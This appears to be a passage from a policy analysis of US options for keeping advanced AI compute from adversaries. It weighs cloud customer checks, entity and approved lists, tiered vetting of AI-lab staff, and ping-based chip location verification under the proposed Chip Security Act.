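To catch customers who split their work among providers, Heim and Egan also suggested that the Commerce Department collect figures every six months on how much computing power US providers rent to each region. A sudden rise in smaller Chinese rentals might mean that someone was dividing up a large project, or that Chinese companies were sending minor jobs abroad to free their own chips for training. Officials could use the regional totals to decide where to look, but not to identify individual customers.

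Verifying a customer's identity is harder. Fist, who wrote the analysis that Welch introduced, pointed out that anyone who can pay for a frontier training run can also afford false papers, shell companies and disguised IP addresses. But few customers can pay for one, so a provider can spend days checking each of them. A provider ought to question a new company that has no products and asks for thousands of chips. Nvidia approved Megaspeed within four days of the company's founding, which suggests that a supplier that profits from the sale may not.

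### Costs and lost customers

The American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, accepts that the Remote Access Security Act and a related bill on AI systems would hamper adversaries, but expects both measures to limit US innovation too. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* describes renting chips through the cloud as the easiest option for organisations that cannot buy them. It adds that the Act would require more customer checks, and that such restrictions involve a trade-off with commercial competitiveness.

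Some foreign customers may leave because of what the checks reveal to their cloud provider. The 2024 proposal would have made cloud providers report on how foreign customers trained certain models. Fist doubted that a French AI laboratory would want an American cloud company to know this, since such companies often build competing models. He suggested trusted execution environments, a kind of secure hardware that might let a customer prove facts about a training run without showing its code or data.

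Others may leave for a rival that asks fewer questions. Heim and Egan warned that a blanket ban on Chinese customers would push demand towards less regulated countries and encourage China to develop its own technology. The United States would lose the revenue and sight of what those customers were doing. They wanted the State Department to help persuade other countries to adopt similar checks.

A narrow threshold addresses much of the complaint about cost. A student, a shop or a typical start-up will never train a model with 10^26 operations, so it would never have to show a provider anything beyond its payment details. The threshold does less to address lost revenue, because the customers above it spend the most, and a large French laboratory is the sort of customer who might object. BIS's November threshold of roughly 760 chips is also far lower. It affects only customers with a covered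 head office, but an operator has to investigate others as well to identify those customers.

### Banning or approving named organisations

In 2023, CSET analysts also advised against broad controls on everyone in China, because they thought such controls were infeasible and might backfire. They preferred to look for ways to stop particular actors, such as the Chinese armed forces and companies complicit in the surveillance of Uyghurs in Xinjiang. The EAR's rules on US persons already covered military intelligence, but that essentially meant only the intelligence branches of armed forces. In December 2022, Congress let BIS restrict American support for foreign "military, security, or intelligence services" in general, but BIS had not added this power to the EAR when CSET wrote.

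The 2024 proposal would also have let the Commerce Department order US providers to restrict a particular foreign customer with a pattern of malicious cyber activity, or customers from a whole jurisdiction, according to Welch and Fist. Providers would have had 180 days to comply, during which a malicious customer could have kept using the service. The order would have lapsed after 365 days unless the department extended it.

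A good list predicts risk better than citizenship, because officials add organisations for what they have done or whom they work for. It also turns away few innocent people. But deciding who belongs on it is difficult. China's policy of military-civil fusion encourages civilian companies to share technology with the armed forces, and CSET considered it nearly impossible to be confident that any Chinese organisation was purely commercial. Other governments may also disagree with Washington's choices, and a foreign cloud company can then serve the customers it has listed.

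Listed companies have found ways around these controls too. CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* says the Chinese AI company iFlytek rented access to Nvidia's A100 chips through third parties. It also mentions accusations that SenseTime, another Chinese AI company, used intermediaries to buy banned components. Miller & Chevalier notes that BIS's long-standing policy was to apply these controls only to the organisations and addresses it had listed. The suspended rule on affiliates would close part of that gap, but a company with a new name and no visible link to its owner would still pass screening.

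Under an approved list, like the one the Commerce Department used for Mythos 5 in June, no organisation gets access until officials have examined it, and this includes front companies. The supplier needs to confirm only that a user works for an approved organisation. However, harmless organisations also have to wait, and large companies with lobbyists in Washington will probably get on the list sooner than a three-person security firm in Ohio or a university in Kenya. An employer's confirmation also does not show that the employee is trustworthy.

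### Vetting staff one by one

Khawam and Schnabel want AI companies to judge foreign employees by their contacts and conduct, and to match the effort to the harm each person could do. In Just Security, they suggest roughly three levels:

- For most employees, the company would check immigration status and restricted-party lists.
- People who work with unreleased models, or test models for help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, would also go through a review of their "substantive contacts" with certain countries.
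- The few who could move model weights or disable safeguards would face something like the investigation for a government security clearance, including questions about foreign influence and money troubles. The vetting would continue after they started work.

Export-control law already lets some firms screen employees for contacts with listed countries instead of going by nationality alone. Section 126.18 of ITAR allows this, as does the EAR's rule for some foreign firms' employees. These contacts include continuing contact with a listed country's agents or nationals.

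Khawam and Schnabel recommend combining vetting with logs of employees' prompts to internal models and the models' responses. Defence contractors log who opened which file, but an AI model can produce controlled information that is in no file. Logging prompts and responses would also help to detect misuse by anyone, including Americans.

Of all the alternatives, this one assesses the risk most directly. But nearly every researcher from Wuhan has "continuing contact" with Chinese nationals, because her parents live there. If reviewers count phone calls home against her, the review will become a slower and more intrusive nationality test. A company could reduce this problem by vetting everyone in the two higher levels, whatever their citizenship. It would then also have a chance of noticing an American with large gambling debts, whom a citizenship check would miss.

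The eleven senators would reply that no review can detect a threat that nobody has made yet. Continuous vetting partly answers this objection, but a frightened employee may hide the threat, and a company can't listen to her family's calls. It makes sense to protect access to weights in other ways too, such as by requiring two people to approve any copy.

State law also makes vetting harder. A Californian employer that hires an outside firm to investigate someone's background generally has to disclose what the investigation covers, get written permission and let the person ask for a copy of the report. But Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that a candidate should not see a counterintelligence assessment. A presidential memorandum issued a week before the Anthropic letter may offer a solution. It directs the Pentagon, the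 Energy Department and the intelligence agencies to help willing AI companies with security, possibly including vetting. The agencies could keep the sensitive material and give the company only a recommendation, though this would make it harder for the employee to correct a mistake.

Vetting an employee does not remove the need for a licence. Existing exceptions let companies release some controlled technology to nationals of partner countries, but no comparable exception covers Chinese nationals. A company must apply separately for each Chinese national, include a résumé, and keep the person away from the controlled work until BIS decides. Under ITAR, the policy is to refuse such licences. Khawam and Schnabel therefore suggest keeping some employees out of weapons-related tests while letting them use the model for other work.

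The method also does not scale to customers. A laboratory can interview a few hundred people about their finances and travel, but no company will do the same for everyone who subscribes to a chatbot.

### Tracking where the chips are

The last alternative is to track the hardware rather than people. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026, compares several ways to check a chip's location by how verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable they are. It favours a ping-based system, with physical inspections to follow up suspicious results, over video inspections or inventory software.

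In such a system, a "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a random challenge. The chip answers with a cryptographic signature, and the server measures how long this takes. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 km per millisecond, so a reply within 5 milliseconds puts a limit on the distance:

```
distance ≤ ½ × round-trip time × signal speed
         = ½ × 5 ms × 200 km per ms
         = 500 km
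```

A chip in Shanghai would need at least 38 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore, about 3,800 km away. Its owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem further away, but can't make it seem closer without stealing the chip's secret key. A chip shown to be within 500 km of Singapore could be in Singapore, Malaysia or Indonesia, but not in China.

CSET concludes that location checks would give investigators leads and raise smugglers' costs, at a "feasible but non-trivial cost". It also warns that the method has significant shortcomings that have received too little attention. It recommends letting companies try different methods before BIS prescribes one, and making a single body responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even after several resales. When a slow network makes a law-abiding owner's data centre look suspicious, the owner faces an inspection, but no individual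 loses access because of their citizenship.

The Chip Security Act would require some form of verification for exported advanced chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0, according to Legis1, which describes a version that gives the Commerce Department 180 days to impose the main requirements. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) points out that the committee's text of March 2026 allows a year. That text lets the department choose among several mechanisms, of which pings are only one. Rehman, a blogger who stresses that she has no legal experience, objects that the text mentions "periodic" inspections, not surprise ones. Her objection is reasonable, because an owner who knows the date can move chips before the inspectors arrive.

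The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. Nvidia seems to have been less doubtful in private. Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, told MIT Technology Review that the company's representatives had reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster has an interest in the bill and no written record of the exchange, and Nvidia did not comment.

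Nvidia has also said it wants no backdoors, kill switches or spyware in its chips. Center for AI Safety's *The Chip Security Act* replies that the bill explicitly forbids them. But the sentence it quotes only bars people from reading the bill as requiring mechanisms that hinder a chip, such as a kill switch or geofencing, so a company would still be free to add one.

A chip's location does not show who is logged in. The 2,304 chips that INF Tech of Shanghai used in Jakarta were where Indosat had installed them, so they would have passed every location check based on ping times. An amendment that Huizenga (2026) drafted in June directed the Commerce Department to study ways of verifying whether someone had illegally diverted "or accessed" a chip. Verifying access would need information about accounts and users, which timing measurements don't provide.

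By July, the Act was on course to be included in the Senate's annual defence bill with the AI Overwatch Act and the MATCH Act, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Banks, 2026). *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (Techkoll, 2026) lists all three in the negotiated text that appeared on 8 December. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reports that the House could vote that week. As of 9 December, the bill had not become law.

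Chris McGuire, the former White House official, said the bill would also make the Commerce Department require licences for remote access to AI chips. In his summary, he did not specify whether the requirement would depend on the user's citizenship, the location of the customer's head office or something else.
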